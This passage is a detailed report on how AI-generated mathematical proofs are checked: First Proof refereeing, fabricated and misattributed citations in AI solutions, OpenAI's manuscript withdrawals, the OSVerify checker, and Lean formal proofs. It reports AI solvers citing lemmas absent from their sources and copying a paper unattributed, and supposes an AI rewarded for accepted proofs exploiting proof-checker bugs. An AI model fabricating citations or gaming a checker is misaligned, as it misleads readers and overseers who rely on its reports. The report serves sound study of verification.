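Some values of *p* are easy to rule out. With three coins of equal weight and *p* = 0.4, a total of at least 0.4 requires at least two heads, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. This is less than 0.4, so the property fails. Similar examples rule out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

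The hard part is the range below 1/3. The mathematicians who posed the problem had proved the property only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that proving it for the full range might be as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. Two of the AI solutions claimed to settle the full range. Both relied on a lemma that compares unequal weights with equal ones, and cited published work for it.

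The cited sources did not contain the lemma in either case. Referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA system's version, and ChatGPT's version was slightly stronger than an open conjecture. Each proof relied on its lemma for all the difficult steps. Much of the remaining argument was correct, so a reader who trusted the citations would have thought the proof complete and careful.

ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 contained an even more blatant error. It quoted a theorem that was practically the statement to be proved and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such statement, and all three referees noticed this.

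A proof can also fail because a cited result is slightly weaker than the argument requires. Problem 5 asks whether a certain random process has at most one *invariant distribution*, a distribution that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT's argument needed a property to hold from every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only outside a set that has probability zero under the known invariant distribution. The argument fails because a second invariant distribution could lie entirely within that set. The editors remark that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

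ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that it attributed to two sources, one of which covers only a special case while the other is irrelevant. After spending a long time on the claim, the referees concluded that it was probably true but that proving it would take substantial work. Besides confirming that a cited paper exists, a referee therefore has to find the exact statement, compare its conditions with those in the solution and, if the statement is missing, work out whether someone could prove it.

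Other solutions used a real source without naming it. Several answers to Problem 2 followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and kept its labels for points. A human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism. The answers could still pass under the grading rules, and three did.

### Marks below zero

For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to discourage systems from submitting wrong answers. Without a penalty, a system loses nothing by submitting a proof that is almost certainly wrong, and a referee has to read it. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and a blank earns nothing. A proof with probability *q* of being correct then scores *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) points on average, so submitting it is better than leaving a blank only when *q* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for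 a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

For First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), thirty reviewers again met for two days, this time at Carnegie Mellon University. They gave each solution separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, without knowing which of the five systems had written it.

ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Each problem had a correct solution from at least one system, ignoring faults in writing and citation. First Proof counts these scores as an improvement of two problems for each system over the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, this apparently gives credit for the problem it had lost to the technical fault. The problems were new, so the comparison is only approximate.

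Every submission from Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors. Reviewers considered it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025.

Penalizing wrong answers seems to have had a limited effect. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered, but GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten, of which only seven were correct, and Humanize submitted proofs, none of which succeeded. A penalty can discourage a system from submitting a proof it rates as doubtful, but it doesn't help when the system rates a flawed proof as correct. The published results don't include a run of the same systems without the penalty, so we can't tell from them how many wrong answers it prevented.

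Citations improved but remained a weakness. In the second batch, referees found missing or incorrect references in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. In the third, they considered the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

### The price of a verdict

If each of the 30 referees worked for both days in June, they spent 60 person-days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half per solution. This excludes travel, the editors' work and any reading outside the meeting. First Proof gave each referee some research funding, but its report does not say what the refereeing cost.

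ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost about $12 each to produce. By October, solutions from GPT-6 Astra cost $3.60 each, but the number of referees and the length of their meeting stayed the same. Experts' time is therefore likely to limit how many AI proofs mathematicians can trust. Feng and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suspect that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more reliable.

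Several features of the solutions slowed the referees down. None of the answers to Problem 2 or Problem 7 included a figure, though mathematicians in those fields would expect one. One correct proof mixed its technical arguments with so little explanation that a referee found it hard to check line by line. Another, on Problem 10, had the right approach, but one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it.

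These proofs were at most 12 pages long. At the same rate per page, a 300-page proof would take nearly 40 working days. It could take longer, because readers must keep track of definitions and conditions from many pages earlier, or less time if much of the proof is routine and the experts know where the difficulty lies.

A team can save this time by having a model referee the proofs, but the verdict is less certain. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that their system's own verifier accepted full solutions to nine of the ten second-batch problems, including Problem 4, on which none of the four official systems had made substantial progress. The researchers caution that such verdicts differ from expert validation. An expert would still have to read the proofs to establish how many of the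 nine are correct.

### When good writing stops being evidence

Referees have traditionally used the quality of the writing as a quick guide to how much attention a proof deserves. People need years to learn to use a field's terminology correctly and organise a long argument, and they usually learn the mathematics in that time too. Fluent writing was therefore some evidence of a careful author, and clumsy writing was a reason for suspicion. But a language model can write fluently about an argument that doesn't work, and the mathematician Terence Tao, who helped to develop the UCLA system, has argued that polished writing no longer signals competence.

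The second-batch reports support this. Referees found one of the rejected solutions to Problem 8 lucid and readable, except for a vague paragraph in place of the crucial step. All three referees of a solution to Problem 6 considered it mathematically correct, although one called it "not well written". Another referee called a correct answer to Problem 7 the most poorly written of the four and the least like a mathematician's work.

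Writing quality and correctness were also mismatched in the third batch. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, but about a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. A referee who used style to decide which proofs to read closely would have trusted some bad proofs and neglected some good ones. The amount of detail is an equally poor guide, since these systems often give the most detail where a mathematician needs the least. It is better to start with the step that an expert expects to be hard.

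### Why the miss rate stays hidden

Suppose a panel receives 100 proofs, 40 of them flawed. It rejects 34 of the flawed proofs and accepts the rest, so it misses 15% of the flawed ones. But if the panel's verdicts are also the official record, the record will list 34 flawed proofs and 66 correct ones, and the panel's miss rate will appear to be zero. Only later evidence can expose the other six. Such evidence sometimes emerges, as it did for OpenAI's attempt at Problem 2, but nobody can count the errors that remain undiscovered.

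Two referees' separate lists of errors can provide a rough estimate of how many errors a proof contains. Suppose each referee finds eight errors in a long proof, and six of them are the same. The second referee found six of the first one's eight, or 75%. If the second referee found the same share of all the errors, the proof contains about 8/0.75, or between 10 and 11. Together the referees found ten different errors, so perhaps one remains. Agreement between referees doesn't show how many errors they missed, since they also agree when both overlook the same error.

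This calculation requires the referees to work independently and every error to be about equally easy to find. Both conditions are doubtful. Specialists in one field share a sense of which steps are standard, so they may all accept the same unproved step. The First Proof referees could also ask each other questions. Their reports are public, so someone could attempt the estimate, but it would probably be too low.

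First Proof contains a small independent check on its referees. The mathematicians who posed the problems knew the answers, so any solution that argues for the opposite answer must be flawed. Momus argued for the opposite answer on Problems 1 and 8, and the referees rejected both solutions. These were easy cases, because a referee who knows the right answer can reject such a solution before finding the error.

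Experts do miss serious errors in easier mathematics, as Huang and colleagues found when they re-examined olympiad proofs that human graders had passed. They looked only at proofs that a model had flagged, so their results can't be used to estimate how often graders are wrong.

To measure the miss rate directly, researchers would have to plant known errors in some proofs, mix those proofs with sound ones and give them all to referees who don't know how many errors to expect. They would record which errors each referee found, how long the search took and how confident the referee was. OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment had known answers and a time limit, but its judges were contractors checking school-level word problems, so it doesn't show how well specialists find errors in research proofs.

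The First Proof rounds included no planted errors, so they don't show how often experts miss errors or reject sound proofs, or how either rate changes with proof length. The second-batch report gives the dates of the meeting but not how long each referee spent on a solution, and its four ratings don't record how sure the referees were. Even if the referees had judged all 39 solutions correctly, we wouldn't know how well they would do on a proof of several hundred pages.

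## Which errors got past review in AI proofs released to the public?

Errors that every referee missed are sometimes found after a proof is made public, because many more people and programs then check it. The largest release of AI proofs so far was on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model.

### Half the results came out unverified

OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

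An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. In late November, seven weeks after the release, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI probably included other kinds of checking in its figure or counted the results differently, since otherwise the share with formal proofs would have fallen from about 50% to 42% after the company had promised to add more.

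The number of problems the model failed to solve also affects the share of released proofs that are flawed, because even a strict check lets some flawed proofs through. If OpenAI's checks had wrongly accepted 1% of 3,600 failed attempts (both numbers are invented), the release would contain 36 flawed families, about a tenth of the total. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failed problems, which would make it easier to estimate the real share.

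### Errors that sank a proof

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that broke a central argument, and that the other two depended on a construction that the same error invalidated. Each withdrawn file now has a note explaining the gap.

A wrong sign can invalidate an argument that relies on terms cancelling. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69, but with plus signs throughout, the sum grows without limit.

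Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while the later Infobae article credits outside experts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised to see one error spread across several manuscripts, and that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first. Papers in a release like this share lemmas and constructions, so the number of withdrawals can differ greatly from the number of mistakes; here, one mistake led to three withdrawals.

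Human authors make errors that spread in the same way. In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Fan Zheng (2026) examined a published proof that uses a computer program to establish a series of numerical bounds. The result is part of an argument that solutions of certain fluid equations can become infinite in finite time. Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof, and all of them remain in the version published in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* in 2025.

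One of the 11 defects comes from overlooking that multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. The program encloses each quantity between a lower and an upper bound. If *K* lies between 2 and 3 and *f* is −1, their product lies between −3 and −2, so the upper bound on the product comes from the *lower* bound on *K*. A program that always used the upper bound on *K* would give −3 as the upper bound on the product, which is wrong when *K* is 2. Two of the other defects are a test that is five times too weak and an equation with two signs reversed.

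A single wrong bound in this kind of proof can invalidate every later bound that uses it, whereas a local gap in a conventional proof may leave the main idea intact. Zheng concludes that the published computation does not prove the theorem, though the audit does not show that the theorem is false. He plans to publish a simpler, corrected proof.

Zheng used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare formulas with code and to write test scripts, then confirmed each numerical defect with an exact calculation that others can repeat. His findings are therefore easier to trust than a model's assessment of a written argument, which a reader can confirm only by redoing the mathematics.

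### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts in the first days. According to Infobae, it repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and fixed one outdated citation. Some of these changes are mathematical and others editorial, so far fewer than fourteen of the manuscripts may have contained wrong proofs. The revised manuscripts and the three withdrawn ones make up 2.4% of the release. That is a poor estimate of the true error rate, since nobody could have read most of the manuscripts so quickly.

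Progress since then has been slow. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 number theory manuscripts, found only seven relevant, and reported that just one had a formal proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. OpenAI keeps the old versions public when it issues corrections, so outsiders can at least trace what changed.

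Some mathematicians avoid relying on the text at all. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) builds on one of the October manuscripts but bases its result on a formal proof, reusing parts of OpenAI's Lean code unchanged. When a result has no formal proof, someone still has to check the prose.

### How OSVerify looks for errors

OSVerify, a system developed mainly at Stanford, checks proofs written in ordinary language. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes its two agents, a *proposer* that searches for possible errors and a *validator* that judges them:

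1. The proposer divides the proof in two at a natural boundary, then divides each half again. It examines the whole proof, the halves and the quarters, and always has the full text available. For each suspected error, it explains why the error might invalidate the proof.
2. The validator receives one suspected error at a time, along with the problem and the full proof. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial. In the tests it repeated this judgment 16 times, and the share of "substantial" verdicts became the error's score.
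3. The system rejects the proof if the score of any suspected error reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to limit how many valid proofs the system rejects.

The proposer works much like the halving method of Huang and colleagues, which caught more flawed proofs but also rejected more correct ones. The validator is meant to remove those false alarms. The researchers expected a model to find a specific accusation easier to judge than a whole proof. On proofs from First Proof, gpt-oss-120B ranked a randomly chosen flawed item above a sound one 68% of the time when it judged whole proofs and 90% when it judged individual accusations.

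The table shows the share of flawed proofs that the same model rejected when the threshold was set so that it rejected at most 5% of the valid ones. The researchers used a fairly weak model to imitate cases where a proof is too hard for its checker.

| Source of the proofs | Flawed / valid | 16 votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
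| Hard2Verify | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With only 35 or 37 valid proofs, the 5% limit allows just one false alarm. The researchers also chose the best threshold using the test proofs themselves, so the method would probably do worse on new proofs. Even with these advantages, the best version accepted 38% of the flawed research proofs.

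Adding the validator to Pseudo-Formalization, the method that checks a proof module by module, raised the share of flawed solutions rejected on Hard2Verify from 0% to 92.6% when no false alarms were allowed. With one false alarm allowed, the share rose only from 89.6% to 94.4%. The large first gain therefore seems to depend on how the system scored a single valid solution.

### Mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints

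With stronger models in both roles, the team ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem in its field. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and the planar unit distance problem among their topics. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions remained valid after revision.

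The team chose which eleven papers to check, and famous problems may involve longer and harder arguments than other problems. If the eleven were a random sample, one could be 95% confident that at least three quarters of all such papers contain a mistake of this kind. A reader deciding whether to use OSVerify would also need to know how many of its other objections the experts dismissed.

The people reporting these cases have an interest in the outcome. Shurui Liu helped develop OSVerify, wrote the survey that describes its successes, and co-wrote the paper on the Manin constant, which is OSVerify's best-documented case. However, the mathematical error in that case is simple enough for readers to check themselves.

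### A false claim that passed twelve checks

An *elliptic curve* is a smooth curve with an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x*. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has maps onto it from another kind of curve, called a modular curve. The *Manin constant* measures how such a map scales one natural quantity relative to another, and Yuri Manin conjectured that, for the best choice of map, it is always 1 or −1. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) gives a proof, first obtained by AI, of this conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years.

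The models' first attempt claimed to prove the whole conjecture, but the authors noticed that it proved only a weaker statement. After the models had produced a proof of the full conjecture, Chi ran twelve independent checks on a draft with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which objected to this claim:

*L*_E ∈ **Q***w* for every elliptic curve *E* over **Q**_p.

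Here *L*_E is apparently the curve's formal logarithm, a power series in *w* that turns the addition of points near zero into ordinary addition. According to the claim, the coefficients of this series are always rational. But the *p*-adic numbers, **Q**_p, include many that are not rational, and the curve's own coefficients can be among them.

When *p* is 7, for example, **Q**_p contains a square root of 2. The squares of 3, 10 and 108 leave remainder 2 on division by 7, 49 and 343, and each of these numbers agrees with the previous one up to a multiple of the smaller power of 7. Continuing in this way defines a 7-adic number whose square is exactly 2. Now take the curve

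*y*² = *x*³ + √2 *x*² + *x*.

Its formal logarithm begins *w* + (√2/3)*w*³ + …, and √2/3 is not rational, so the claim is false. The coefficients do lie in **Q**_p, and they are rational if the curve's equation has rational coefficients.

The Manin conjecture concerns only curves with rational coefficients, for which the claim is true. This makes the mistake easy to overlook and may be why it could be repaired. OSVerify suggested corrections for the three places the error affected, and a second run with GPT-6 Astra found no further problems.

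This result fits earlier evidence that a model asked the same question again tends to miss the same error. An older model found the mistake when it followed a different procedure, which suggests the procedure mattered. But this is one error in one draft, and Chi and colleagues did not set out to compare methods under equal conditions.

OSVerify has also caught errors that invalidated a draft proof. Liu describes a case in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two ways of building a basis in representation theory give the same result, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated the proof again.

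### An error that came from the PDF

Reviewers can make mistakes too, as they did when assessing an earlier OpenAI release. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, all with formal proofs in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten written chapters.

An early audit reported that a lemma in Chapter 6 had a condition the wrong way round. The chapter concerns *parallel repetition*, in which players play *n* copies of a game at once. The lemma assumes that the players have won every game in a set *D*. The condition is that their average probability of *losing* each remaining game exceeds some number δ.

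If the average probability of losing exceeds δ, then at least one remaining game has a probability of losing greater than δ. Adding that game to *D* multiplies the probability of winning every game in *D* by less than 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the condition continues to hold, ten such additions reduce the probability to less than 35% of its starting value. A condition that the average probability of *winning* exceeds 0.1 would not guarantee this reduction, since the players might win every remaining game.

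The manuscript marks losing with a bar over the symbol for winning. The software that extracted the PDF's text dropped the bar, so the auditor read the formula without it. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could have led to a counterexample. The September version withdraws it because the typeset page states the condition correctly. An AI verifier that reads extracted text runs the same risk, and running it repeatedly on the same file wouldn't help.

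With that objection gone, the September version reports no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result. This does not establish that all ten written proofs are correct, because three of the chapters had only one assessment and several assessors accepted parts of the argument without rederiving them. On Chapter 8, which concerns a conjecture about the volume of convex shapes, one assessor asked for minor revisions and the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check.

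Sienicki and Sienicki classify that case as "verification incomplete", a category separate from confirmed errors, unresolved gaps and omissions that a reader can fill in. The distinction is useful because a verifier limited to yes or no would have to label Chapter 8 either correct or wrong. Chapter 7 has the strongest outside support, because a later paper proves a stronger theorem that implies the chapter's main conclusion if the two use the same definitions and assumptions.

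### Months of reading and eight hours online

AI tools have also helped to find errors in a proof written without AI. Alessandro Masullo claimed in a manuscript to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends Riemann's conjecture about prime numbers to a wider family of functions. According to iXBT's Russian news report *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026), the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad studied the manuscript for several months, sent Masullo detailed comments and had so far viewed it favorably.

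Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's manuscript on 20 November 2026, the same day Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Within eight hours, several mathematicians had told Vakil about errors in Masullo's argument that various AI models had helped them find.

It would be unfair to treat this as a simple contest between an expert and AI. Conrad had not finished, and the original plan was to spend about another year improving the text at Stanford before showing it to a wider group of specialists. Once it was online, many people could read it at once, each starting with the part they knew best, and both people and models judged which objections were sound.

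It is also too early to say whether these errors are fatal or repairable. Vakil wants every problem fixed to mathematicians' satisfaction before anyone treats the proof as verified, and he does not yet vouch even for its overall strategy.

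## Does a computer-checked formal proof remove the problem?

A computer-checked formal proof almost eliminates the problem of errors in individual steps, since nobody has to search a long argument for the step that fails. The reader instead has to trust the program that checks the proof and the formal statement of the theorem.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. A Lean development consists of definitions, statements of theorems and proofs. Most authors take their definitions from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that Lean's users maintain together. With Mathlib loaded, this is a complete proof that *n*² + *n* is always even:

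```
theorem sq_add_self_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with ⟨k, rfl⟩ | ⟨k, rfl⟩
  · exact ⟨2 * k ^ 2 + k, by ring⟩
  · exact ⟨2 * k ^ 2 + 3 * k + 1, by ring⟩
```

The first line is the statement, in which ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The second line splits the proof into two cases, *n* = *k* + *k* and *n* = 2*k* + 1. Each of the last two lines gives the number whose double is *n*² + *n* and uses a built-in procedure called `ring` for the algebra.

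A language model that reviews a written version of this proof may fill in a missing odd case without mentioning it. If someone deletes the last line of the Lean version, Lean reports an error, because one of the two cases has no proof.

Lean divides this work between two components, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares to a company's bookkeeping and audit. The *elaborator* is large and expands shortcuts such as `ring` into a full proof in a minimal language. The *kernel* is small and checks every inference in that proof. If a fault in the elaborator produces an invalid inference, the kernel should reject it. In his slides *Lean*, de Moura tells users they need to trust only the kernel.

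This is why a proof's length no longer affects how reliably its validity can be checked. In the earlier example of a 2,000-step argument, a verifier that catches 90% of errors misses two on average, and it would miss 2,000 if the argument were a thousand times longer. A correct kernel misses none at either length, though a longer proof takes more computing time to check.

A person must still read the first line. Suppose it had an extra assumption that *n* is less than 0, and its conclusion were that *n*² + *n* is odd. Lean would accept a very short proof because no natural number is less than 0, so the theorem would be true but apply to no number. The reader also needs to know how Mathlib defines `Even` and which axioms the proof uses. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof or declare an unproved claim as an axiom, but a single command lists all the unproved assumptions a theorem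 depends on.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026 consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no ordinary paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One person working at the pace of the First Proof referees would need more than a century to check those pages.

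The statement is much shorter. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Mathlib's two-line version. In ordinary language, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The function is zero at those negative even numbers, so the statement would be false if it included them. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to return something everywhere, so the statement excludes that point too.

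A reader must also trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. Both the definition and the statement come from the project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They existed well before the proof, so Alpöge could not have adjusted them to suit it. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which it probably could not have done if the basic definitions had been wrong.

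Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as checked in Lean. A day after it, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof met all four criteria:

| Question | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version. |
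| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with a separate file that imports only Mathlib. |
| Is the Lean proof valid? | Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. |

Compiling Lean code also runs it, so malicious code could in principle interfere with the check. The checkers therefore worked from an exported file of about 62 gigabytes that contains only data. The checker nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the file in 28 minutes with 80 parallel threads. A newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes with 64 threads.

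Sutherland also confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis and the four other main theorems in the code depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. None of the checkers found an invalid step. However, older versions of two checkers could not process the file because they did not support one kind of definition in it, and another checker reached its time limit on five of the 175,187 files, then accepted them with a higher limit.

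Sutherland published the files, logs and commands from his checks, so anyone whose computer has enough memory can repeat them. This matters because he used Claude Code to run the checks, which might seem circular for a proof that Claude helped to write. Several people have repeated the runs, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, obtained the same results on another university's computers.

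### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which Claude had written under their direction. Outside volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting everything that the final theorems did not use. ITHome reports in *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* that this would have removed only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries and then restructured it. He also replaced parts of the mathematics with new arguments.

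The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer. It proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it, according to Rubinstein.

Shortening the proof did not make the theorem meaningfully more certain, since the kernels had already accepted the long version. It mainly helps people who want to understand the argument, and they still have a lot to do. When Sernau posted the code, no mathematician had read it through. Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

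Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI models, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered claims stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Other people have posted AI-assisted accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but nobody independent has fully reviewed either, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. These accounts are ordinary prose, so they can contain any of the faults that formal proof rules out. A reader who doubts a step can at least look for the corresponding lemma in the Lean code.

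### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. According to the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

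The disproof worked only because of a bug in the kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes excerpts from the developers' account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

*The Lean Language Reference*, the documentation from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, explains that the kernel did not fully check one complicated kind of data type. nanoda did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it shortly before, so Lean FRO advised users to update both programs.

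Two checkers could therefore accept the same false proof. But the two bugs were unrelated, unlike the shared blind spots of language models, and an honest author would be very unlikely to trigger both by accident. The combination mainly helps someone deliberately trying to get a false proof accepted.

An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might have a reason to exploit bugs in the proof checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent do this without being explicitly asked to. AI models have nevertheless become very good at finding such bugs, and several more were discovered in 2026, in Lean and in other proof checkers.

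Lean's developers responded by simplifying the logic that a checker has to implement and by encouraging more independent checkers. A public comparison site now lists 36. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Users must still trust that proof and the computer that runs con-leche, but the same proof covers every later theorem con-leche checks, whereas a referee has to read each new proof carefully. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, so it is very unlikely that the proof passed because of a bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

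### Wrong statements with valid proofs

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, report figures for Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems written in Lean. By 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 statements, and contributors had made 511 fixes for misformalization, about one for every seven statements. The share of faulty statements could be lower, since some may have needed several fixes, or higher, since the count leaves out errors nobody has found yet.

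The team's own dataset shows how hard it is to avoid such errors even with great care. Over ten months, they wrote formal statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They reviewed each statement for missing hypotheses, odd special cases and disagreements with the paper. Then they had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for mistakes:

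| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| The published theorem lacked an assumption | 7 |
| The formal statement contained a mistake | 11 |

22% of the statements were still wrong after expert review. The team confirmed the findings and corrected all the mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported another since.

The omissions in the seven published theorems were mostly trivial. One theorem gives an upper bound on a positive quantity, and the bound includes the factor log ℓ. The statement allows ℓ = 1, but log 1 is 0, so the bound would be 0 and the theorem would fail. A human reader assumes that ℓ is at least 2, but a literal translation into Lean would be false.

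Errors that make a statement too strong usually come to light because nobody can prove the theorem or somebody disproves it. An error that makes a statement too weak, such as an unnecessary assumption, is more dangerous because the theorem becomes easier to prove and the kernel accepts the proof with no sign of a problem. The AI auditors in this study were therefore also told to look for suspiciously easy proofs. They caught 11 mistakes after human review, which suggests that language models can be valuable at this stage, where they only have to examine about a page instead of thousands of steps.

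### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. A Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, for instance by reaching infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that the proof had passed checkers people had built themselves.

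Liu reports that mathematicians nevertheless disputed whether the formal statement captures the informal one, and who deserved the credit. A breakdown without a force is the stronger result, because it also settles the case with a force, which can be zero. The reverse does not hold, because a cleverly chosen force might cause a breakdown that would not otherwise happen. The official prize problem accepts an example with a force only if the force meets certain conditions of smoothness and decay, so whether a formal statement matches the prize problem depends partly on exactly how it describes the force.

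Someone has to compare the formal statement with the informal one, clause by clause, and people may disagree about what the informal one means. More checkers can't settle such a disagreement. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already had a short statement of it that experts accepted.

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown without a force, together with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote his notes that month, they had not released the numerical part of the proof, and nobody had independently checked the rest. The size of a Lean library doesn't show whether it contains the whole argument.

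A similar caution applies to an extension of the Riemann proof that the company Axiom Math announced on 29 November. Root.cz reports that an independent check confirmed the code compiles, but that the code depends on three extra axioms. These axioms are meant to state published theorems, and someone still has to compare them with the originals. If an axiom were even slightly stronger than the published theorem, the proof would assume something that the theorem does not establish.

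### How much comes with a formal proof, and what it costs

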